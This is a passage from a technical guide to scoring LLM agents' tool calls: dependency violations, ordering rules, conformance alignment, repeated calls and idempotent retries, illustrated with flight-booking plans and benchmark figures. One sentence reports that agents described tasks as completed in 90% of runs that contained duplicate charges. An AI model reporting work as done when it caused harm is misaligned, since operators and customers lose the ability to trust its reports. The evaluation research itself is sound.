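| Broken arrows ÷ arrows into the plan's calls | 3/4 (75%) | 0/6 (0%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| Calls with a late prerequisite ÷ all calls | 0/3 (0%) | 0/6 (0%) | 0/6 (0%) |

The second rule counts arrows because a call can lack several prerequisites at once. Four arrows lead into Plan A's calls, and only the one from Confirm to OrderTrip is satisfied. Counting arrows gives more weight to calls that need a lot of data, such as OrderTrip, which accounts for three of the four.

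The third rule counts only sequencing mistakes. Plan A has none, because the calls it needs never appear. One argument for this rule is that the edit count already includes missing calls, and the first two rules count their effects again. However, the third rule gives a perfect score to a plan that includes a call to order a trip but no call to create it. The most informative option is to use the first rule and report late and missing prerequisites separately.

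Roy and colleagues define their score as the percentage of calls in a plan that don't follow the dependency structure. Their example is a call that comes before its parent, so the score might count only calls whose prerequisites appear later in the plan. They don't state the rule outright, but their explanation of the results suggests that calls whose prerequisites never appear also count. They link Mistral-7B's high rate of API violations to its short plans, and leaving out calls can raise the rate only if missing prerequisites count. Their decoding method also permits a call only once all its parents are on the list of completed calls, with no exception for parents that never appear.

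On this reading, all ten models in the main comparison often made calls without the necessary data. Depending on the model and prompt, the average violation rate ranged from 22.6% to 49.6% for API dependencies and from 2.8% to 24.0% for flow steps. Asking for a thought before each call helped most models follow the flow but did much less for API dependencies. When the prompt included all the flows, asking for thoughts cut Vicuna-13B's step violations from 15.1% to 6.7%, while its API violations barely changed, from 35.2% to 35.5%. That fits the pattern in Plan A, where a model makes one call for each step of the flow and leaves out the calls the flow doesn't mention.

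FLAP's decoding lowered MPT-7B's API violations from 29.6% to between 1.3% and 2.1%, depending on the version. Some violations remained because the method lowers the score of a premature call but doesn't block it.

### What belongs in the denominator

BookTrip, the invented call in Plan C, isn't in the graph, so it has no prerequisites to violate. If the program counts it as an ordinary call, Plan C has one violation in six calls, or 17%. Leaving it out gives one in five, or 20%. Treating it as a violation gives two in six, or 33%.

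Excluding invented calls makes the most sense, because the API hallucination rate already counts them and keeping them in the denominator would let a model improve its score by inventing more tools. If Plan C had ten invented calls instead of one, its rate would fall from 17% to 7%, even though its OrderTrip call would still lack a trip and payment details.

Repeated calls also lower the violation rate. Once an agent has called GetAirports, it can call FindFlight any number of times without a violation. This probably explains why, in the FLAP paper's harder setting without thoughts, Koala-13B had a lower rate of API violations than MPT-30B (24.0% compared with 33.4%), even though its plans needed about nine times as many edits. Koala's repetitive plans contained many more calls that happened to be permitted.

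Even the calls that open and close a session can lower the violation rate. If Plan A included InitSystem, Start and Finish, it would still have two violations, but in six calls instead of three, so its rate would fall from 67% to 33%. An evaluator should therefore leave such calls out of the count. Reporting the share of plans with at least one violation is also useful, because padding a plan with extra calls can't lower it.

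### Alternative prerequisites

Where a call needs any one of several others, the program can store its prerequisites in groups. CreateTrip has two:

- Confirm
- FindFlight, FindHotel or FindRentalCar

The program flags CreateTrip unless the list of completed calls includes at least one call from each group. Without groups, it would flag CreateTrip even in the gold plan, giving a perfect plan a violation rate of 17%.

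Groups can also include information from the customer, such as an airport code that makes GetAirports unnecessary. To apply this rule, the program has to read the customer's messages as well as the calls.

MANTRA's rules can use "or" only to combine checks on whether a call occurs. An evaluator can use it to require that the agent made one of the three searches, but not that the search came before CreateTrip. Checking the order requires a separate rule for the search that fits the request.

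### One omission, several violations

A single missing call can cause several violations. The number depends on how many other calls need it and on whether a flagged call still counts as completed. This table shows what happens when one call at a time is missing from the gold plan, using the API graph:

| Missing call | Flagged if flagged calls count as completed | Flagged if they don't |
|---|---|---|
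| GetAirports | FindFlight (20%) | FindFlight, CreateTrip, OrderTrip (60%) |
| FindFlight | CreateTrip (20%) | CreateTrip, OrderTrip (40%) |
| Confirm | CreateTrip, OrderTrip (40%) | CreateTrip, OrderTrip (40%) |
| CreateTrip | OrderTrip (20%) | OrderTrip (20%) |
| GetPayInfo | OrderTrip (20%) | OrderTrip (20%) |
| OrderTrip | none (0%) | none (0%) |

If flagged calls don't count as completed, leaving out the airport lookup produces three times as many violations as leaving out the request for payment details. That might be realistic, because a flight search without an airport code returns nothing and every later call that depends on it fails. But the model might supply the right code without the lookup, in which case those later calls would work. Counting flagged calls as completed is simpler for a plan, because a missing call then flags only the calls that directly depend on it. The evaluator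 doesn't have to choose when scoring a trace, because the trace records which calls returned a usable result.

The last row shows the most serious gap. A plan that does everything except place the order has no violations, because no other call depends on OrderTrip. An agent that makes no calls also has no violations. Evaluations should therefore report the number of missing calls alongside the violation rate.

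*Cutscene Agent* (2026), from Kuaishou's GameMind Lab, reports both dependency and completeness scores. Its agents build animated scenes for video games, using dozens of tool calls to place characters, speech and cameras. The researchers tested eight models on 65 scenarios in March 2026. They calculated the dependency score as 1 minus the number of violations divided by the number of arrows that apply to the run. The seven flagship models scored between 98.5% and 100% on dependencies. They did less well on completeness, making between 90.9% and 100% of the essential calls. MiniMax M2.5 respected 99.2% of the dependencies but left out about one essential call in 11. The eighth model, the older and smaller Qwen 2.5-72B, scored 76.1% for dependencies and 56.6% for completeness.

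The formula doesn't specify whether an arrow applies when the prerequisite never occurs. Plan A would score 25% if it does and 100% if it doesn't, because then only the arrow from Confirm to OrderTrip would apply.

### Rules over whole traces

Rules over traces can express requirements that a dependency graph can't, such as forbidding a call or requiring the agent to order every trip it creates.

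Elkoussy and Perez write such rules in AgentLTL, which is based on linear temporal logic, a notation that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Two of its operators are G, for "at every point from now on", and F, for "now or at some later point". They can express rules such as these:

- G(CreateTrip → F OrderTrip): whenever the agent creates a trip, it must order one later.
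- G(not FindHotel): the agent must never search for hotels.

AgentLTL has a shorter form for simple ordering. Before(CreateTrip, OrderTrip) is true if the first CreateTrip in the trace comes before the first OrderTrip, and false if either is absent. Because the rule compares only first occurrences, Before(Confirm, OrderTrip) would be true for an agent that books two trips and asks the customer to confirm only the first. A variant of the rule can compare the second confirmation with the second order.

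MANTRA's ordering rules treat absent calls differently from AgentLTL's, and even from one another:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | No calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL: Before(CreateTrip, OrderTrip) | fails | passes | fails |
| MANTRA: CreateTrip before OrderTrip | passes | passes | passes |
| MANTRA: OrderTrip after CreateTrip | fails | passes | passes |
| MANTRA: CreateTrip precedes OrderTrip | fails | passes | fails |

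MANTRA applies a "before" or "after" rule only if the first call named in the rule occurs, so "CreateTrip before OrderTrip" and "OrderTrip after CreateTrip" are different rules, even though they mean the same thing in ordinary English. Plan A never calls CreateTrip, so it passes the "before" rule even though it orders a trip that doesn't exist. To express a prerequisite, an evaluator should use "after" and name the dependent call first. This form is also the closest match to the prerequisite check above, because it passes an agent that makes neither call.

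### AgentLTL's compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez combine their rules into a single score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the agent followed:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

The rules for each task are generated from its gold trace and sorted into six layers. The table shows the range of pass rates for seven models when the rules are not enforced. The models range from Gemma-4-26B to Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters.

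| Layer | What it checks | Weight of each rule | Lowest and highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | the agent took the right branch and avoided the other one | 2 | 65–100% |
| 2. Stated arguments | values given in the prompt are correct | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| 3. Global sequence | all the required calls occur in the gold order | 4 | 11–69% |
| 4. Pair order | one particular call comes before another | 3 | 14–81% |
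| 5. Call counts | each tool has the required number of calls | 3 | 86–98% |
| 6. Exact arguments | all values are correct, including calculated ones | 1 | 68–100% |

All seven models did worst on the global sequence layer. Pair order was the second weakest layer, and because each task has several pair rules, it accounted for 55% to 77% of the weight that models lost.

These figures may reflect missing calls as well as correct tools called in the wrong order, because a missing call also fails the ordering rules. Suppose the flight task had one sequence rule, six pair rules (one for each arrow in the API graph) and six count rules (one for each tool). A plan that matched the gold plan except for a missing CreateTrip would fail the sequence rule, three of the six pair rules and one of the six count rules. It would have no calls out of order, but it would pass 0% of the checks in layer 3, 50%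 in layer 4 and 83% in layer 5, the same ranking as in the study. With the weights above, it would lose 4 + 9 + 3 = 16 of 40 points and score 0.60. Plan B, which has a call out of order, would fail only the sequence rule and score 0.90.

### Why MANTRA found the opposite

Anand and colleagues tested six models on their 285 tasks, with five attempts at each. The models were smaller than most of those in the AgentLTL study, and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and four open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They failed 10,895 checks in all:

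| Reason for failure | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required call is missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| The other call in an ordering rule (the "anchor") is missing | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| Both calls occur, in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| No option in an "or" rule holds | 105 | 1% |

The first two rows make up about three quarters of the failures. Anand and colleagues conclude that their benchmark mainly measures whether agents call the right tools at all, not whether they call them in the right order.

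Part of the contrast with AgentLTL arises because its definitions classify a missing anchor as an ordering failure. Moving those 2,006 checks into the ordering category would raise that category's share from 2% to 21%, but missing calls would still be the most common failure by far.

Omissions can't explain all of AgentLTL's ordering failures either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 85% of the sequence checks but only 5% of the count checks. The benchmark has eight tools, so a task with one count check per tool has at most eight. Even if every failed count check fell in a different run, at most 40% of runs (8 × 5%) would have a wrong count. If each run has one sequence check, at least 45% of runs called every tool the right number of times and still failed on order. The model's answers were also mostly correct, which would be unlikely if it were skipping many calls.

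Elkoussy and Perez blame many of the ordering failures on models that make several calls in one step when the procedure requires them one at a time. Their rules compare steps, so two calls in the same step apparently count as out of order. Making the calls together is a problem if the second needs the first one's result. If the calls are independent, doing so may only save time, which would be consistent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct answers.

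The tasks differ as well. AgentLTL's prompts describe the whole procedure, so the difficulty is keeping track of a long series of calls. In MANTRA, most tasks take only a few calls, but the agent has to work out which parts of a manual apply. It is therefore more likely to skip a step than to make calls in the wrong order, since a short trace has fewer calls to misorder.

MANTRA's 58% probably overstates how often agents skipped a step, because MANTRA also counts a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments as missing. AgentLTL puts missing calls and wrong arguments in separate layers.

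MANTRA is the closer comparison for a company whose agent works from a written policy, since half of its domains are customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Its agents most often left out lookup calls. In the retail domain, they omitted get_item_details 615 times and get_order_details 357 times.

Skipping a lookup can also lead an agent to do something it shouldn't. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6-36B made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, so it did not change it and passed all five attempts. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, looked up the order once, went straight to changing it and failed all five. They failed the checks for the missing lookups and the check that forbade the change, so one mistake appears in two rows of the table.

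Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent changed something before looking anything up, which they call the premature-write rate. An evaluator can calculate it without a dependency graph by labelling each tool as reading or changing data. On the cabin-safety manual, the rate ranged from 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66% for Gemma 4 among the five models with reported rates. But a single earlier lookup, relevant or not, keeps a write from counting as premature. Gemma 4 has a rate of 0% in the retail domain, even though it changed that order without making the lookups that mattered.

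### Aligning a trace with a process model

Companies compared what staff did with what the procedure required long before they used language models. This comparison is called conformance checking, and it is part of process mining, the field that analyses the records business software keeps of each case. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main families of methods. One turns the procedure into rules and counts the violations, much as AgentLTL does. Another, token replay, runs the trace through a diagram of the procedure and records where a required activity is missing. The third, alignment, the current state of the art, combines edit distance with a description of every permitted order.

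An alignment starts from a process model, a formal description of all the sequences that the procedure allows. This can include activities that may come in any order, branches and loops. The program searches for the permitted sequence that is closest to the trace and pairs the two using three kinds of move:

- A synchronous move pairs a call in the trace with the same call in the permitted sequence.
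- A log move marks a call that is in the trace but has no partner in the permitted sequence.
- A model move marks a call that the procedure requires but the trace lacks.

Synchronous moves are normally free, and the other two have a cost, often 1 each. The best alignment is the one with the lowest total. This is the best alignment for Plan C if the gold plan is the only permitted sequence:

| Plan C | Gold plan | Move |
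|---|---|---|
| GetAirports | GetAirports | synchronous |
| FindFlight | FindFlight | synchronous |
| FindFlight | none | log |
| BookTrip | none | log |
| Confirm | Confirm | synchronous |
| none | CreateTrip | model |
| none | GetPayInfo | model |
| OrderTrip | OrderTrip | synchronous |

The total is 4, the same as Plan C's sequence distance without substitutions. The two are equal whenever the procedure allows only one sequence and each log or model move counts as 1. When the procedure allows several sequences, the total is the distance to the nearest one. Evaluators could get the same result by comparing a plan with every valid sequence, but with a process model they don't have to list the sequences, which would be impossible for a procedure with an unlimited loop.

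Fitness converts the cost into a score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost in the worst case)

The usual worst case is that nothing matches, so every call in the trace is a log move and every call in the shortest permitted sequence is a model move. Plan C's worst case costs 6 + 6 = 12, so its fitness is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Plan A has a cost of 3 and a worst case of 9, so its fitness is also 0.67.

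Plan B's fitness depends on whether the company requires payment details to come after CreateTrip. If it does, the early GetPayInfo call is a log move and its absence after CreateTrip is a model move, so the alignment cost is 2 and the fitness is 0.83. If only the data dependencies matter, Plan B is one of 15 permitted orders and its fitness is 1. To switch between these two cases, the evaluator changes the process model but not the scoring method.

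Alignment also avoids two problems with counting violations. It counts a missing Confirm only once, even though two later calls depend on it, and it still counts a missing OrderTrip once, even though no other call depends on it. It can also distinguish late calls from absent ones, because a late call appears as both a log move and a model move, while an absent call appears only as a model move.

Two alignments can score the same but mark different calls as misplaced. For example, if an agent asks for confirmation just before searching for flights, the program can mark either call. An alignment also doesn't show which later calls lacked the data they needed, so a developer who wants to know why a booking failed still needs the prerequisite check.

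Rehse and colleagues say one reason companies don't use conformance checking more is that many of the techniques require a lot of computation, although they note that efficiency has improved considerably. To find an alignment, the program has to search combinations of a position in the trace and a state of the procedure. If five calls can come in any order, there are 32 possible states, one for each set of calls already made. With 20 such calls, there are more than a million. A flight booking has far too few calls for this to matter, and traces with the same sequence of calls can share one alignment, so a thousand conversations may need only a few dozen alignments.

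Another obstacle is that these methods have traditionally checked only the sequence of activities, so a basic alignment treats an order for the wrong trip as a perfect match. Researchers have extended the methods to cover data and the people who carry out each activity.

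## Counting repeated calls

The repetition rate is the share of calls in a plan or trace that repeat an earlier one. If an agent calls a tool three times, two of those calls are repeats. Plan C has six calls and searches for flights twice, so its rate is 1 in 6, or 17%. Plans A and B have a rate of zero. The edit count already includes Plan C's second search as a surplus call, but with a separate rate, a developer can see whether surplus calls come from choosing the wrong tools or from repeating earlier calls.

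### What counts as the same call

To count repeated calls, a program can compare the tools' names alone, the names and arguments, or the names, arguments and results. This invented trace shows how much the choice changes the count. BOS and PVD are the airports in Boston and nearby Providence.

| Call | Result | Same tool | Same tool and arguments | Same tool, arguments and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
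| FindFlight, BOS | timeout | | | |
| FindFlight, BOS | flights 12 and 15 | repeat | repeat | |
| FindFlight, PVD | flight 40 | repeat | | |
| FindFlight, BOS | flights 12 and 15 | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| FindFlight, BOS | flight 15 | repeat | repeat | |
| Repetition rate | | 80% | 60% | 20% |

A FLAP plan contains only tool names, so a program can compare only those. That works for the flight task, where the gold plan uses each tool once. In a trace, comparing names alone would penalize an agent for calling the same tool again to check a second airport, so comparing arguments as well is a better default.

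Counting calls as repeats only if their results match, as well as their tool names and arguments, identifies lookups that returned nothing new, but it can miss the most harmful repeats. If an agent places the same order twice, the system may return two different order numbers, so the calls don't match. An evaluator should therefore compare names, arguments and results for lookups, but only names and arguments for tools that change something.

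Exact comparison also misses small variations. In *MEMTRACK* (2025), a test of agents that work across several office systems, agents often called list_tickets() and then list_tickets(limit=100). *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of training agents to make fewer calls, allows for such variations by counting near-duplicates. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the Jaccard similarity between the two calls is at least 0.8 for the arguments and 0.9 for the result. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined.

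### Justified repeats and loops

Some repeated calls are legitimate. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts a repeat as a defect only if nothing important has changed since the earlier call. It exempts reruns that validate a change, commands whose output varies over time, and deliberate batches. A customer-service agent has similar reasons to repeat a call, such as booking for a second passenger or checking whether a seat is still available.

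Retries after a failure are harder to judge. *ChromaFlow* (2026) distinguishes temporary failures, where a retry may work, from errors that will recur every time. For example, a search that timed out may succeed on a second attempt, but a rejected PIN will be rejected again.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, includes an extreme case of repeated calls. Grok 4.6 only had to tell a customer the status of an order, but it asked for a PIN, which the task didn't require, and the simulated customer made one up. The agent submitted that PIN 18 times and got the same rejection each time. Between attempts it looked up the order and got the result "Delivered", but it kept asking for the PIN until it reached the 600-second limit. Of its 19 calls, 17 were repeats. A check for missing calls would not have flagged this run, because the agent made the one call the task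 needed.

A program can flag this kind of loop by looking for a repeated call that returns the same error, with no new information from the customer in between. It shouldn't require the calls to be consecutive, since the order lookup interrupted this loop. Agents can also alternate between two calls, which *ProcCtrlBench* puts in a separate category.

Repeats that are far apart are more ambiguous. In *MEMTRACK*, an agent based on GPT-5 fetched the same ticket in its 8th and 25th calls, and in another run it listed unread messages in its 11th and 23rd. The benchmark counts both repeats as redundant, but new messages could have arrived in the meantime, and the agent can't know whether anything has changed without checking. For data that changes often, an evaluator could set a minimum interval and count a repeat as redundant only if it comes sooner.

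### When a repeat does harm

Repeating a lookup mainly wastes time and money. The result also stays in the conversation, where the model has to process it again at every later turn. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) tested a filter that removed searches similar to earlier ones. The filter cut token use by 11% and left answer quality almost unchanged, which suggests the removed searches contributed little. But the runs took 18% longer, because comparing the searches took more time than it saved.

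Repeating a booking or a payment can cost the customer money. Agents usually repeat a call after a timeout, which doesn't show whether the action went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated billing, email and other services in 25,930 runs. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs.

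Checking whether the first request succeeded doesn't help if it is still being processed. Suppose OrderTrip times out and the agent finds no booking. If the request failed, the agent should order again, but if it goes through a minute later, ordering again creates a double booking. The agent sees the same evidence in both cases. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this problem without a known limit on how long requests take. In such cases, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They did better when they had no way to check, because they then usually asked a human operator.

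The solution is to make the tool idempotent, so that a second identical request has no further effect. Some tools are idempotent by nature, such as the refund tool in Li's simulation, which returns the money only once even if the agent refunds the same charge twice. A tool that adds $50 of credit to an account would add the credit twice. Tools like this can accept an idempotency key, a code that the agent or its software sends with each attempt at the same action. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, a tool that receives a repeated key returns the stored result instead of running again. It keeps keys for 24 hours by default.

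Li compared a version in which only two tools accepted keys with one in which every tool that could create a duplicate did. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate, for four models combined:

| What went wrong | Keys on two tools | Keys on all these tools |
|---|---|---|
| The action went through but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action went through after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% | 7% |

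The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it when they retried. Software that attaches keys automatically can prevent this, but it has to generate them carefully. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If a customer wants two identical gift cards, both orders could get the same key, and the second would have no effect. A retry in the next time window could get a new key and create a duplicate.

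An evaluator needs to know whether a tool is idempotent before deciding how serious a repeated call is. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, includes an idempotentHint label for this purpose. Tools without the label count as unsafe to repeat. But whoever runs the tool supplies the label, and nothing enforces it.

Counting calls also misses some duplicate bookings and payments. When the network delivers a request twice, the trace contains one call and a normal reply, so the repetition rate is zero even though the customer has paid twice. Li instead counts completed actions in the services' own records, and includes a double charge even if the agent later refunds it. The agents' reports did not help identify duplicates, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

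A low count isn't always good. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that counting only duplicates rewards an agent that never retries, even when a retry would be safe. Such an agent may leave the customer without a booking.

### Two formulas that can disagree

Cao and colleagues use exact duplicates, meaning calls with the same tool and arguments:

redundancy score = 1 − (duplicate calls ÷ all calls)

Higher is better. Su and Wang (2026), in *LAMMI-Pathology*, a study of agents that analyse tissue images, compare every pair of calls:

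redundancy rate = pairs with the same tool and similar inputs ÷ all pairs

"Similar" means a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. A trace with *n* calls has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. The table shows the share of duplicates from the first formula before it is subtracted from 1, so lower is better in both columns.

| Trace | Duplicate calls | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C, if both searches have the same arguments | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
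| The PIN loop | 17 of 19 (89%) | 153 of 171 (89%) |
| Five different lookups, each made twice | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| Three flight searches that differ only in the date | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The last row assumes that each search has seven arguments, such as the two airports, the date and the cabin class. Any two searches share six of their eight distinct values, so their similarity is 0.75. A customer with flexible dates needs all three searches, yet the pair formula gives the worst possible score. The formula also understates the problem in the row above, where half the calls were unnecessary, because most pairs are two different lookups. The share of duplicate calls is easier to interpret and is a better default for customer service, where a single changed date or name can make a call necessary.

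Neither formula measures quality on its own. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the only model with a perfect redundancy score was Qwen-3.5-9B, which had also looked efficient because it made so few calls. They also trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to use financial tools. After training, it made five to seven calls per question instead of about two, and its F1 for choosing tools rose from 0.22 to as much as 0.58. Its redundancy score fell from 0.96 to between 0.90 and 0.92, so it repeated calls slightly more often even though it had become much better at choosing tools.

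### Calls that an agent could have left out

A call can be unnecessary without repeating an earlier one. Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs by two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web searches, files and calculations. They found that 82.8% of the runs contained at least one call that the agent could have skipped or merged with a neighbouring call. These calls made up 68.0% of all calls.

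Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each call in turn. Ye and colleagues compared its labels with their near-duplicate rule on a later set of 7,964 calls. The rule flagged 1,307 of them, or 16%, and the judge labeled nearly all of those removable. That supports its labels for repeats, but most of the calls it labeled removable were not near-duplicates. For the later set, the judge was also given the correct answer and the whole run, so it could easily label a search pointless even if it was reasonable to try at the time.

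A training experiment provides some independent evidence that many of the calls were unnecessary. Ye and colleagues trained the 9B model with a reward that penalized repeated calls twice. In the setting that produced the fewest calls, the model made 59% fewer calls on GAIA, and its success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. But on 2Wiki, a set of questions that need fewer steps, its success rate dropped from 75.8% to 63.2%, probably because it had started skipping calls it needed.

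The 68.0% figure is weak evidence about customer service because the GAIA agents had no customer and no company procedure to follow. The calls that the judge classified as removable included rechecking a fact after the agent had enough information to answer, and a bank may require that kind of check. A judge that evaluates calls only by whether they helped produce the answer could mark authentication as removable.

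### Whether a call improved the chance of success

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the value of a call by its effect on the outcome. The marginal tool utility of call *i* is

Δ(*i*) = P(success after calls 1 to *i*) − P(success after calls 1 to *i* − 1)

A call's utility is the change in the agent's chance of success, so a call that raises it from 60% to 75% has a utility of 0.15. Tool efficiency is the share of calls with a utility above zero. A repeated lookup that returns nothing new should have a utility of about zero, while a useful retry should have a positive utility, so this measure could separate them without a list of exceptions.

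The direct way to estimate the probabilities is to restart the agent many times from just before and just after each call, and compare how often it succeeds. A run with six calls has seven restart points, so 100 restarts from each would take 700 runs. Even then, if the chance of success is near 50%, the margin of error for each call's utility is about 14 percentage points. The evaluator also needs a simulated booking system that can return to an earlier state.

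Iskandar and Gamez instead had GPT-5.4 read the run before and after each call and judge whether the call had raised the chance of success. This takes one judgment per call but doesn't show how much the chance rose. They tested two agents on 25 software faults, first with tools for reading logs, developers' chat and support tickets, and then with only the logs.

| Model | Tools | Useful calls | Average tool efficiency | Faults fixed |
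|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | logs, chat, tickets | 82 of 204 | 36% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | logs | 58 of 87 | 72% | 9 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | logs, chat, tickets | 32 of 104 | 37% | 9 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | logs | 23 of 43 | 59% | 9 of 25 |

Removing the chat and ticket tools didn't reduce the number of fixes, which fits the judge's rating of most calls to them as useless. When the logs were removed too, the agents fixed six and five faults. These differences are small, and removing whole tools doesn't test the judge's verdicts on individual calls. All three tools only read data, so the study doesn't show whether the method works for bookings or refunds.

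This definition can undervalue essential calls. If an agent always calls GetAirports next, nearly every restart from just before that call will include it, so the chance of success is about the same before and after the call. The call's measured utility is then close to zero, even though the booking depends on it. An evaluator could avoid this by blocking the call in the "before" restarts. For calls such as Confirm, success must also include following the procedure. If success means only that the database contains the right booking, asking the customer first may appear to add nothing.

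## Reading the scores together

The table below compares the scores for the three flight plans with those for the gold plan, the gold plan without its last call (OrderTrip), and an empty plan (no calls).

| Plan | Missing calls | Surplus calls | Sequence distance | API violations | Flow violations | Invented tools | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
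| Gold without OrderTrip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Empty | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The sequence distance doesn't allow substitutions. The API violation rate leaves invented calls out of the count, and for flow violations, any call in a step completes that step.)

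Of Plans A, B and C, only B can book the flight, so a sensible score would rank it well above the other two but below the gold plan. None of the columns does this reliably. The flow score ranks Plan B last of the six plans. The edit count, which adds the missing and surplus calls, is the same for Plan B and the gold plan. The sequence distance comes closest, but it ranks Plan B below the gold plan without OrderTrip, which ends without a booking.

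The four percentages measure faults in the calls an agent made, so the empty plan, which makes no calls, has no violations, invented tools or repeats. If the percentages are averaged, the empty plan ranks first with 0%, ahead of Plan B with 4%, Plan C with 13% and Plan A with 17%. If an evaluator treats unreadable output as an empty plan, every unreadable plan would also lower the average violation rate. Evaluators should therefore calculate the four percentages only for readable plans with at least one call, and report how many plans this excludes.

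It makes sense to look at missing calls first, since a plan that leaves out half the work can look good on everything else. After that, combinations of scores are more informative than any one of them:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing calls, many API violations, few flow violations | The model makes one call per flow step and leaves out the calls the flow doesn't mention | Plan A |
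| No missing or surplus calls, but a sequence distance above zero | The calls are right and the order is wrong | Plan B |
| An invented tool and a missing call with a similar purpose | The model knows what to do but not what the tool is called | Plan C |
| Missing calls and no violations | The agent stopped early or never started | Gold without OrderTrip |
| Few violations, many surplus calls and repeats | Permitted but useless calls dilute the violation rate | a looping model |

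### Ten models from the FLAP experiment

Roy and colleagues tested ten open models with between 1.1 and 40 billion parameters. Each model wrote one plan for each of the 260 customer requests under each of four conditions (thoughts on or off, with all flows or only the relevant one). The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. These models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the figures don't show what current models can do, but they do show how the scores behave on a large number of real plans.

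These are the results with all flows in the prompt and a thought before each call:

| Model | Calls per plan | Edits | API violations | Flow violations | Invented tools | Repeats | Readable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder-1.1B | 15.0 | 13.0 | 34.1% | 18.2% | 13% | 27.6% | 99.6% |
| ToolAlpaca-7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 44.8% | 17.6% | 19% | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 11.7 | 11.4 | 38.8% | 24.0% | 19% | 39.0% | 100% |
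| MPT-7B | 16.1 | 12.4 | 29.6% | 11.9% | 4% | 35.1% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8 | 2.8 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 0% | 2.9% | 99.6% |
| Koala-13B | 12.2 | 9.1 | 24.0% | 9.0% | 10% | 24.4% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 7.0 | 4.3 | 35.5% | 6.7% | 4% | 4.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama-13B | 10.1 | 8.7 | 31.0% | 4.7% | 4% | 21.9% | 98.9% |
| MPT-30B | 5.9 | 2.7 | 32.5% | 5.7% | 1% | 2.9% | 96.9% |
| Falcon-40B | 7.8 | 5.4 | 36.4% | 9.0% | 5% | 10.3% | 100% |

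The best model is MPT-30B, Mistral-7B or Koala-13B, depending on the score. Koala has the lowest rate of API violations, but nearly a quarter of its calls are repeats and its plans need nine edits, so it fits the last pattern in the previous table. No model came close to following the API dependencies under any of the four conditions.

Larger models didn't always need fewer edits. Mistral-7B needed about as many as MPT-30B and half as many as Falcon-40B. Training on tool use didn't help either, since ToolAlpaca had the highest rate of API violations and tied for the highest rate of invented tools.

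The next table shows how many of the ten models did better or worse after each change to the prompt. The first change was made with all flows in the prompt, and the second with thoughts on. Where the numbers don't add up to ten, the remaining models stayed the same.

| Score | Adding thoughts: better / worse | Removing irrelevant flows: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 9 / 1 | 10 / 0 |
| Flow violations | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |
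| API violations | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 |
| Invented tools | 1 / 9 | 6 / 3 |
| Repeats | 3 / 7 | 7 / 3 |
| Readable plans | 0 / 8 | 7 / 2 |

Writing a thought before each call made most models better at following the flow. Mistral's flow violations fell from 10.6% to 3.1%. Writing thoughts also shortened some excessively long plans, and Falcon-7B went from 56 calls per plan to 12. But nine models used more nonexistent tools, seven repeated themselves more, and API violations were as likely to rise as to fall.

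ToolAlpaca's call to SuggestCars, a tool that doesn't exist, may show why models are more likely to invent tools when they write out thoughts. The call came right after the thought "I need to suggest cars to the customer", which restates the flow. A later thought about promotional offers led to a call to ExtractPromotionalOffers, which doesn't exist either. The model seems to have named the tools after its own thoughts instead of looking in the registry.

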